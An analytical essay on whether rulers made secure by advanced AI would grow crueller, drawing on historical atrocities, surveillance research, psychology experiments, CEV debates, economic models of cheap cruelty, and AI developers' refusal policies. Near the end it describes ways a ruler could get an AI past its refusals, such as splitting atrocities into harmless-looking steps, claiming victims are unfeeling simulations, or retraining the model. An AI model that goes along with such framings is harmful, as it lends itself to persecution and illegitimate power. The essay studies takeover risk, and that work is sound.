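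Leopold's character can't explain the difference between the two countries, so cousin_it is right that power mattered. But racism, distance (Leopold never visited the Congo) and rubber mattered too. He abused the Congolese out of greed, and weak checks on his power let him do it. If machines could have tapped the vines more cheaply, he would probably have used them instead. His rule is therefore good evidence that a powerful person will abuse people for profit, but weak evidence that one will torture them when there is nothing to gain.

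Herd overstates the role of ignorance by suggesting that famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. Mao's famine killed about 30 million people. Totalitarian regimes killed about 153 million in intentional mass violence, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Incompetence can't explain most of those deaths, though fear and greed, rather than malice, may explain many of them.

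### The Great Terror and S-21

If fear and ignorance explain why dictators torture people, we would expect the torture to stop once it has served its supposed purpose. Two notorious twentieth-century campaigns fit this prediction better than one might expect.

In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police arrested about 1.5 million people and shot about 680,000 of them. Stalin had already defeated every organised rival, but he feared a war with Germany and Japan. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin wanted to destroy anyone who might help an invader. Moscow gave each region quotas for how many people to shoot and how many to send to camps, and local officials often asked for higher quotas.

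The killing went far beyond any real threat, but it is harder to say how much of the suffering Stalin wanted for its own sake. Interrogators beat prisoners to get confessions and names, with his approval. When one arrested official was slow to confess, Stalin asked whether the man was in a prison or a hotel. But executioners shot most of the victims secretly, and officials told many families that their relatives were in distant camps and not allowed to write. A secret shooting doesn't frighten the public or prolong the victim's pain, so it suggests Stalin mainly wanted these people gone. He stopped the mass operations in November 1938, and recorded political executions fell below 3,000 the next year. His cruelty to old friends looks more personal, but they were a tiny share of the victims.

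S-21 was the Khmer Rouge's secret prison at Tuol Sleng in Phnom Penh. Between 1975 and 1979 it held at least 12,000 people, many of them Khmer Rouge members, and only about a dozen are known to have survived. According to an interrogators' notebook, the purpose of torture was to get answers, and staff were not to do it for fun. Prisoners confessed to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, and the regime used the names they gave to choose whom to arrest next. The historian David Chandler writes that interrogators also made prisoners pay homage to pictures of dogs with the heads of foreign leaders.

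Most of the plots were imaginary, so almost all of this torture was useless. But the staff usually killed prisoners once they had a satisfactory confession, instead of keeping them alive to suffer. Interrogators who failed to get confessions could end up as prisoners themselves. The homage to the dogs seems more like an attempt to humiliate prisoners, though it may also have been a way to break their resistance.

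How much of the cruelty exceeded its purpose therefore depends on whether we compare it with the real danger or the danger the leaders believed in. Honest AI could have told both regimes that they were torturing innocent people, which supports Herd. But Stalin and Pol Pot led movements that treated doubt as a sign of guilt. A ruler like that might reject the AI's report, or have engineers retrain the AI until it found more traitors.

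### Better surveillance

Recent autocrats have had a small part of the information that loyal AI could provide. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines how they use it. Its theory concerns stable dictatorships that want to prevent protests, which are more likely to succeed when radicals and moderates act together. A ruler can keep moderates at home by providing welfare and other public goods, or jail the radicals if the police can find them.

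Suppose there are 1,000 discontented people, of whom 50 are radicals. Welfare that keeps the moderates content costs 1,000 units, and jailing one person costs 5. If the ruler can't tell who the radicals are, jailing all 1,000 people would cost 5,000, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance identifies the radicals, jailing all 50 costs 250, and the ruler can cut welfare.

To test this theory, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese surveillance system that began with population databases, ID tracking and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so he could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that didn't yet have it. Surveillance increased spending on public security and arrests of political activists, and reduced spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. The main worry is that counties expecting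 unrest might have installed it earlier, but the results held up when Xu used other methods to account for this.

Other work links surveillance to repression. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how mass surveillance and the suppression of civil rights both grew in China between late 2012 and 2020. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to model technology that helps both protesters and the state, and concludes that the technology may, on balance, strengthen authoritarian control.

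But protests can still threaten the autocrats in Xu's theory. A ruler whom no protest could threaten would have no strategic reason to jail the radicals or to provide welfare. Both cruelty and kindness would then depend on what the ruler wanted.

Meanwhile, many autocrats have become less openly violent. *How authoritarianism transforms* mentions Xu's finding alongside the work of Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, who in 2019 described "informational autocrats". These rulers stay in power by manipulating information rather than through terror. They hide their brutality, whereas older dictators advertised it. They also hold elections, falsifying the results if necessary, and talk about the economy and public services much as democratic leaders do.

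The two findings are compatible, since a government can quietly jail a few activists while persuading everyone else that it is competent. The findings also suggest that most modern autocrats do not especially like violence, because they use less of it when something else works better. But informational autocrats hide brutality because they need a good reputation. A secure ruler wouldn't need one, so would have less reason to avoid or conceal cruelty.

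### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tried to test whether power itself makes people worse. In 1972 David Kipnis had students manage fictitious workers they believed were real. Students who could raise pay, cut pay or fire workers tried harder to influence them, thought less of their work and wanted to keep more distance from them than students who couldn't. That fits cousin_it's view, but the study had only 28 students.

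The most famous evidence, Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is weaker. Students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners, but archives later showed that the organisers had coached the guards to be tough. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a mock prison with the BBC thirty years later without such coaching. Their guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners overthrew them.

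A third experiment's result did not replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to remember having power over someone and then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. These people were more likely than others to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, which seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. Many Labs 3, a replication project at about twenty sites, found essentially no effect in 2016.

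Some results support Herd. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen reported in 2009 that people with power were more aggressive if they felt incompetent, and that boosting their sense of worth reduced the aggression. In a later experiment by Fast, Nir Halevy and Galinsky, people who had power but little respect chose more demeaning tasks for a partner, such as barking like a dog. These studies were also small, and after the failure of the forehead experiment we should not rely on them without large replications.

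If they are right, whether secure rule removes the reasons for repression depends on the kind of security. AI could protect a ruler from assassins, but it couldn't make people sincerely respect the ruler, short of altering their minds. It could even make things worse by solving the dictator's dilemma, which is that rulers can't tell real support from faked support. Nero could hope that the applause for his music was real, but with perfect surveillance he would have known who despised it.

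### Would a cruel ruler's values soften?

Herd's optimism depends on what a ruler would want after a long time to think. Writers on AI often discuss this in terms of coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky and defines it as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people we wish we were. Yudkowsky applied it to humanity as a whole, but people also use it for what a single person would want if wiser and better informed.

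Habryka, in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), argues that dictators do terrible things mostly because staying in power requires it. He notes that Putin has friends and people he wishes well, and argues that with unlimited power and time to reflect, Putin would probably want a world full of happy people. Habryka takes seriously the worry that such a ruler would torture enemies forever, but answers that hatred usually has particular targets. Someone who hates Bob could torture Bob, or thousands of Bobs, on one planet while the rest of the universe flourished. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create trillions of new victims, which Habryka thinks hardly anyone would want. He puts the chance that Putin has a basic taste for torture at about 3%.

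This argument is about whether the future would be good overall, and it could be right even if there were a great deal of deliberate suffering. Torturing a thousand people for a billion years would cause a trillion person-years of suffering, which is as much time as all of humanity now lives through in 125 years. An indifferent AI would have no reason to torture anyone like this.

Thane Ruthenis objected in the comments that some people enjoy terrorising others, and that admiration would not satisfy them. Ruthenis added that a religious zealot who discovered that there is no God could still want a hell, because the zealot might have come to see justice as a world in which the wicked burn. Habryka replied that people can reliably give up an urge on reflection even if it is part of human nature.

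Kaj Sotala described a more compulsive hatred, in which someone who hates Bob is furious that he isn't suffering even more. Once Bob's pain reaches its maximum, the hater can only hurt him more by making copies of him, and no number of copies is ever enough. Habryka thought this looked like a dysfunctional loop that a person would be glad to escape. Sotala agreed that some people would, but said others would realise that losing their hatred would bring Bob relief, and would take care to reflect in a way that preserved it.

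I think this is the best reply to Habryka. Reflection corrects mistakes that people want to correct, and someone who hates Bob may not regard the hatred as a mistake. Another commenter made the related point that a person who has depended on ruthlessness for decades may come to value it for its own sake, and defend it after they no longer need it. Security would then come too late to remove the motive.

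The ruler may also never reflect. Zach Stein-Perlman thought this was more likely, because people don't like changing their minds or hearing that they are bad. Habryka found it hard to imagine Putin going centuries without reflecting, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have to work to stay the same. But another reader noted that he could make himself much more intelligent without ever questioning his values.

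*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) argues that the order in which someone gains perfect knowledge and the power to change their own mind can affect whether they keep their hatreds. Suppose Hitler gained both. If the knowledge came first, he might learn that Jews were not responsible for what he blamed on them, and stop hating them. If the power came first, he might make his convictions permanent for fear that learning more would weaken them. The essay's guess is that between 5% and 50% of people would still want others to suffer after gaining godlike powers.

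Commenters thought this too high. One put the share of people who would want large-scale suffering at under 5%, and another guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they aren't under pressure. Commenters also doubted that many people would want to freeze their values, since it makes no sense to freeze a hatred that rests on a factual belief. If the belief is false, the hatred serves no purpose. This argument is convincing for someone who sees their hatred as a means to an end, but a religious believer might freeze their values to avoid losing their faith.

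None of these percentages comes from data. Herd hopes that centuries of reflection will change a ruler's values, but that depends on whether the ruler makes those values permanent first. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 2% chance of beginning to rethink their values seriously and a 1% chance of making their present values permanent instead. Rethinking then comes first two times out of three, however long the reign lasts. In general, the chance that rethinking comes first is *p* / (*p* + *q*), where *p* is the yearly chance of rethinking and *q* is the yearly chance of making the values permanent. A long life therefore helps only if the ruler is much less likely to make their values permanent than to rethink them.

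A punishment could also outlast the grudge behind it. A ruler could order a thousand-year punishment in a moment of anger and then forget about the prisoner, and an obedient AI would continue the punishment unless somebody told it to stop.

### What security removes and what it releases

Two hypothetical rulers, one frightened and one vengeful, have each captured a rebel. For either ruler, torturing the rebel takes effort that counts as a loss of 1 unit, and while the ruler is insecure, the risk of revolt adds a loss of 10. The frightened ruler has no ill will but values the names of other plotters at 12. The vengeful ruler already has the names but would get satisfaction worth 4 from the rebel's pain.

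| | Insecure | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened ruler | 12 − 10 − 1 = 1, so tortures | 0 − 1 = −1, so stops |
| Vengeful ruler | 4 − 10 − 1 = −7, so refrains | 4 − 1 = 3, so tortures |

A ruler who represses people out of fear has no reason to continue once their rule is secure, because they no longer need to know who their opponents are. But security also frees a vengeful ruler to inflict punishments that fear of a revolt had prevented.

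Rulers have mixed motives, but historical evidence suggests that much of their repression comes from fear, greed and false beliefs about enemies. Security would remove the fear, and it would also remove the false beliefs if the ruler were willing to listen.

Secure rule would not remove a ruler's own wish for retribution, at least against old enemies, or the wish to dominate people. Some rulers could satisfy the wish to dominate through admiration, but others could satisfy it only through terror.

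Fear of revolt and the need for officials who would carry out their orders may have restrained sadistic and fanatical rulers, and secure rule with AI would remove both restraints. The typical ruler would probably become less cruel, but the average amount of deliberate suffering might still rise, because it depends heavily on the few rulers who want people to suffer.

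## How abundance and automation change the cost of cruelty

Even a ruler with nothing to fear needs the means to be cruel. Prisons cost money and need guards. Torture eventually kills its victims, and the people who carry it out may refuse or break down. Advanced AI could weaken all these limits, though some of the technology this would require may never exist.

| What has limited cruelty | What might remove the limit | How speculative this is |
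|---|---|---|
| Money | AI and robots that produce goods with little human labour | AI already does a lot of software and office work, but no economy runs without people. |
| Guards | Software that watches prisoners and robots that restrain them | The surveillance exists. Robots that could run a prison don't. |
| The victim's death | Treatments that stop ageing, or digital minds restored from a backup | Nobody has either, and nobody knows whether a digital mind could suffer. |
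| Helpers who refuse or break down | AI that obeys every order | People can already retrain openly available models to refuse less. |

Death has also limited how long a ruler's cruelty can last. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that life extension or a computer emulation of the ruler's brain could let a dictator rule indefinitely.

Digital minds would probably lower the cost of cruelty the most. An American prison spends tens of thousands of dollars a year on each inmate. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost roughly $18 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If engineers could run a suffering digital mind as efficiently as a brain, a year of its suffering would cost less than a thousandth as much as a year of imprisonment. But the hardware might need far more power than a brain.

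### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged, working-class men, is an unusually well-documented case of people who had the chance to refuse to kill. Investigators later interrogated 210 of the men, and *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses those records to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre.

In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up about 1,800 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. The policemen were to send the young men to a work camp and shoot the other 1,500, who were women, children and old people. One lieutenant had refused the day before and been given a different assignment. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes when he told the men their orders. He said any of the older policemen who didn't feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen did.

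More men dropped out once the shooting began. Some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. One deliberately missed his fourth victim, ran into the forest and vomited. Officers excused men who could not go on, and the men who kept shooting got vodka. By dusk the policemen had killed about 1,500 people.

In *Ordinary Men* (excerpted in 2024), his book about the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Refusing was fairly safe. In hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Some men who held back at Józefów got extra guard duty or missed promotions, but the lieutenant went home to Hamburg and was later promoted.

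This makes conscience look like a weak restraint. If one man in five refuses, a battalion of 500 still has 400 killers. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer made no difference to the outcome, because the battalion killed the people it was ordered to kill.

The distress of the men who did shoot had more effect, but it mainly changed who did the killing and where. According to the LitCharts study guide to *Ordinary Men*, Trapp and his superiors worried about general demoralisation, not the few men with moral objections. Afterwards the battalion more often forced Jews onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the worst violence. Decades later, the policemen still found the shooting at Józefów hard to talk about, but they described the deportations with detachment and said they had only been in the cordon.

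Machines would extend this division of labour until no human had to see the victims. Some of the policemen spared people, against standing orders, when nobody was checking on them. An obedient machine would follow the orders even when unchecked, and it would report anyone who spared a victim.

The Józefów massacre lasted one day. Fewer people may be able to bear inflicting agony every day for years, but the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prisons had enough staff, so human reluctance has not made prolonged cruelty impossible. A cruel ruler who relies on human helpers still needs thousands of them to go along, whereas a ruler with obedient machines could act alone.

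### What a ruler would buy

Suppose a ruler has resources *R* and splits them between his own ends, *x*, and units of deliberate suffering, *y*, which cost *p* each:

*x* + *py* = *R*

One unit of cruelty might be a year of one person's suffering. When inflicting it takes fewer resources, how much a ruler inflicts depends on the kind of desire he has.

One ruler always spends 0.1% of his resources on cruelty, much as some people give a fixed share of their income to charity. If his resources, *R*, are 1,000,000, he spends 1,000. That buys 100 units of cruelty at a price of 10 each, or 100,000 units at a price of 0.01 each.

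Another ruler wants revenge on particular enemies and will stop after inflicting 100 units of punishment. At a price of 10 per unit, his revenge costs 1,000, which is a fifth of his resources if he has 5,000 but only a thousandth if he has 1,000,000. A lower price saves him money without leading him to harm anyone else. Most people's desire for revenge seems closer to his, since they usually want a certain amount of punishment.

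A third ruler never has enough. His satisfaction is

*U* = ln *x* + *by*

The logarithm means that each doubling of *x* adds the same amount of satisfaction, so another palace adds less for someone who already has a hundred. Each unit of suffering, however, always adds *b*. A small amount of extra resources therefore adds about 1/*x* per unit if he spends it on himself and *b*/*p* per unit if he spends it on cruelty. He spends on himself until *x* reaches *p*/*b*, where the two are equal, and spends everything else on cruelty.

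If *b* is 0.001 and *p* is 10, he keeps the first 10,000 for himself, so he spends nothing on cruelty if his resources are 5,000 and 990,000 if they are 1,000,000.

| Units of suffering bought | *R* = 5,000, *p* = 10 | *R* = 1,000,000, *p* = 10 | *R* = 1,000,000, *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler who spends 0.1% | 0.5 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Ruler who wants 100 units | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ruler who never has enough | 0 | 99,000 | 99,999,000 |

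While resources are scarce, the ruler who never has enough is the only one of the three who hurts nobody, so an observer could not tell him from someone with no cruel wishes. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about what a person would do with enormous wealth. A fall in the price of cruelty can have the same effect as a rise in wealth. At a price of 0.01, this ruler keeps only 10 for himself, so even with 5,000 he would spend 4,990 on cruelty.

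The ruler who spends a fixed share on cruelty is a case in between, in which the satisfaction from cruelty fades as quickly as the satisfaction from palaces. If it fades more slowly, the share grows as he gets richer. Few people have a wish for others' suffering that never fades, but a fanatic who thinks every sinner must be punished might, and so might some of the people who said in a survey that they would create a hell.

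Experiments give a little evidence about whether people are crueler when cruelty is cheaper. Karakostas and colleagues found that in games designed to test whether people will destroy each other's money, fewer people did so when it cost them something, but the share of money destroyed was not measurably lower. Across their full set of studies, they found no effect of cost on either measure. They could only compare free destruction with costly destruction, so their results don't show what happens as the price falls from high to low. Jeon and Mago found that players responded more to the price when their victims could not strike back. A ruler's victims could not strike back either, so the result suggests that some people would be cruel only if it were cheap, though the players were only destroying small sums of money.

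### Kindness gets cheaper too

The hopeful view of human rule relies on the same arithmetic. A ruler with a budget of 1,000,000 who spends 0.1% of it on other people's welfare can pay for 100 good lives if each costs 10, and for 100,000 if each costs 0.01. Even if his goodwill is weak, he will eventually spend almost everything on others as long as it never fades. This is why Seth Herd expects a ruler who is only slightly kind to make everybody rich.

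A ruler can have both wishes. Suppose that each good life adds *g* to his satisfaction and costs *q*, and that neither wish weakens as he spends more on it. Once he has enough for himself, he compares *g*/*q* with *b*/*p* and spends everything else on the wish with the higher ratio.

Let *g* be 0.002 and *b* be 0.001, so that he values a good life twice as much as a unit of suffering. If both cost 10, he keeps 5,000 of his 1,000,000, spends 995,000 on good lives and tortures nobody. Now suppose the price of suffering falls to 1, while his values and the price of a good life stay the same. He keeps 1,000 and spends 999,000 on torture.

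Nobody knows whether a miserable digital mind would take less computing power to run than a happy one. A happy mind might need friends, variety and an interesting world, while a miserable one might need very little. But the two might also take about the same computing power.

A real ruler's wishes would probably weaken at least somewhat as they were satisfied, so he would devote resources to both kindness and cruelty. He might give most people wonderful lives and keep a few thousand enemies in torment. Abundance would let him do both, where scarcity would have forced him to choose. Making a billion strangers happy does nothing for a prisoner in pain. The ruler's kindness reduces deliberate suffering only if it extends to the people he hates, or if he cares about others who would be distressed by what he does to them.

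### Paying a ruler to stop

People who mind the suffering could offer the ruler something in return for ending it. Whether he accepts depends on whether his wish has a limit.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000,000 units of resources and gets 0.001 units of satisfaction from each unit of suffering he inflicts, at a price of 10 units of resources, but has had enough after 100 units of suffering. If he gave up his revenge, he would lose 0.1 units of satisfaction. About 104,000 in extra resources, roughly a tenth of what he already has, would make up for it. An otherwise identical ruler who never has enough would be giving up 99,000 units of suffering. To compensate him with resources for his own use, others would need to give him about 10⁴⁷, because the more he has, the less satisfaction he gets from each extra unit of resources, while his satisfaction from each unit of suffering stays the same. They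 would do better to offer him something else he can't get enough of.

After a complete takeover, nobody else would have anything to offer the ruler, because he would already own everything of value or could seize it. Bargaining can protect victims only if several powers share the world, or if the ruler wants something he can't take by force, such as sincere respect.

Even between independent powers, deals with fanatics are difficult. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that attempts to bargain over something people hold sacred can easily backfire. It also argues that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises, since someone who thinks you are evil has little reason to keep his word to you. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it. A power known to pay for the release of tortured minds also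 gives others a reason to threaten torture just to collect the money.

### Does scarcity make people cruel?

The analysis so far holds the ruler's wishes fixed while prices and wealth change. But if hardship makes people spiteful, abundance might also weaken the wish to hurt others.

*Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) tested this among herders in southern Namibia. The working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), describes the experiment in detail. All 120 participants were Nama people with the same language and religion, and most lived off their animals. Half came from an area that produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half from one that produced less than 100. The difference was mainly due to the soil, so spiteful people are unlikely to have caused it by ruining the pasture.

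Each herder received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay one dollar to destroy five of an anonymous partner's. In the area with poor grazing, 24 of 60 herders did so, compared with 14 of 60 in the better area. A gap at least this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about one time in 25.

Some of this was fear. Among herders who expected their partner to attack them, 93% attacked in the poor area and 69% in the better one. But the gap also appeared among those who expected no attack (22% against 7%), though these percentages are uncertain because they represent only about ten and three people. The difference between the areas remained after the researchers accounted for each person's herd size, which suggests being poor was not the whole explanation.

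Herders in the poor area still cooperated in a public goods game. They contributed slightly more than the other herders, 4.73 dollars out of 10 against 4.45, though the difference was not statistically significant. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but turn spiteful when nobody can gain and they fear falling behind.

Jeon and Mago report a similar result from a camp for Syrian refugees, where people in districts with fewer facilities destroyed more. But they also describe studies in which rivalry made people more destructive without any shortage. In one, people destroyed more in the game if they had competed beforehand. In another, people with better access to markets tended to destroy more, particularly where religious norms or community punishment were weak. If rivalry matters more than shortage, abundance will reduce destruction only when people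 are competing for things it can supply.

Material abundance doesn't end competition for status, because only one person can be the most admired. David Althaus expects that once material needs are met, the remaining disagreements will be more about values. Greater wealth doesn't settle whether heretics deserve to suffer, for example. Conflicts over status and values could therefore take up a larger share of people's attention, even if there were fewer conflicts overall.

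The experiments are only loosely relevant to rulers. The herders' livelihoods depended on the grass, whereas most of history's cruel rulers were already wealthy. Leopold II, for example, was rich before he took over the Congo. Abundance might make the population less spiteful, and so make a cruel person less likely to rise to power, but more wealth probably won't make a cruel ruler kind.

### Would AI refuse cruel orders?

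Developers can do more about the need for willing helpers than about the other limits on cruelty. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, as human soldiers and officials sometimes have, even if Anthropic itself asks. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ruled out helping with torture, genocide and persecution.

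An AI that reliably refused would do much more to prevent atrocities than the men of Battalion 101 did. If each of 500 men has a 20% chance of refusing, about 400 will obey. But 500 copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, so a 20% chance of refusal means a 20% chance that no copies obey and an 80% chance that all of them do. Refusal by a widely used model could stop an atrocity completely, which human refusals rarely do.

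A ruler might still get an AI to help by dividing the work into harmless-looking steps, as the Nazi bureaucracy did for the officials who scheduled trains and compiled lists, or by telling the AI that the victims are simulations that feel nothing. Developers' published rules describe what they are aiming for, which training doesn't always achieve. The rules also don't cover every system. Anthropic says that its constitution is for its general-access models, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

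A ruler could also reject an AI that refuses. The closest real test is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass spying on Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

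On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

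The dispute was over contract terms, and nobody had asked Claude to torture anyone. The Pentagon also had a reason unrelated to cruelty, since any army would worry about a supplier that could restrict its tools. But almost any government, including a decent one, would have the same reason. If governments generally dislike AI that sets limits on them, they will tend to choose systems that don't, and a cruel successor would inherit those systems.

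The government in this case also met resistance that a ruler of the world would not. Anthropic could refuse, keep its other customers and go to court. Someone who had already taken over could order the company's engineers to retrain the model, or could use a different one. An AI's refusal is therefore most useful before a takeover is complete, when the would-be ruler still depends on systems that other people trained.
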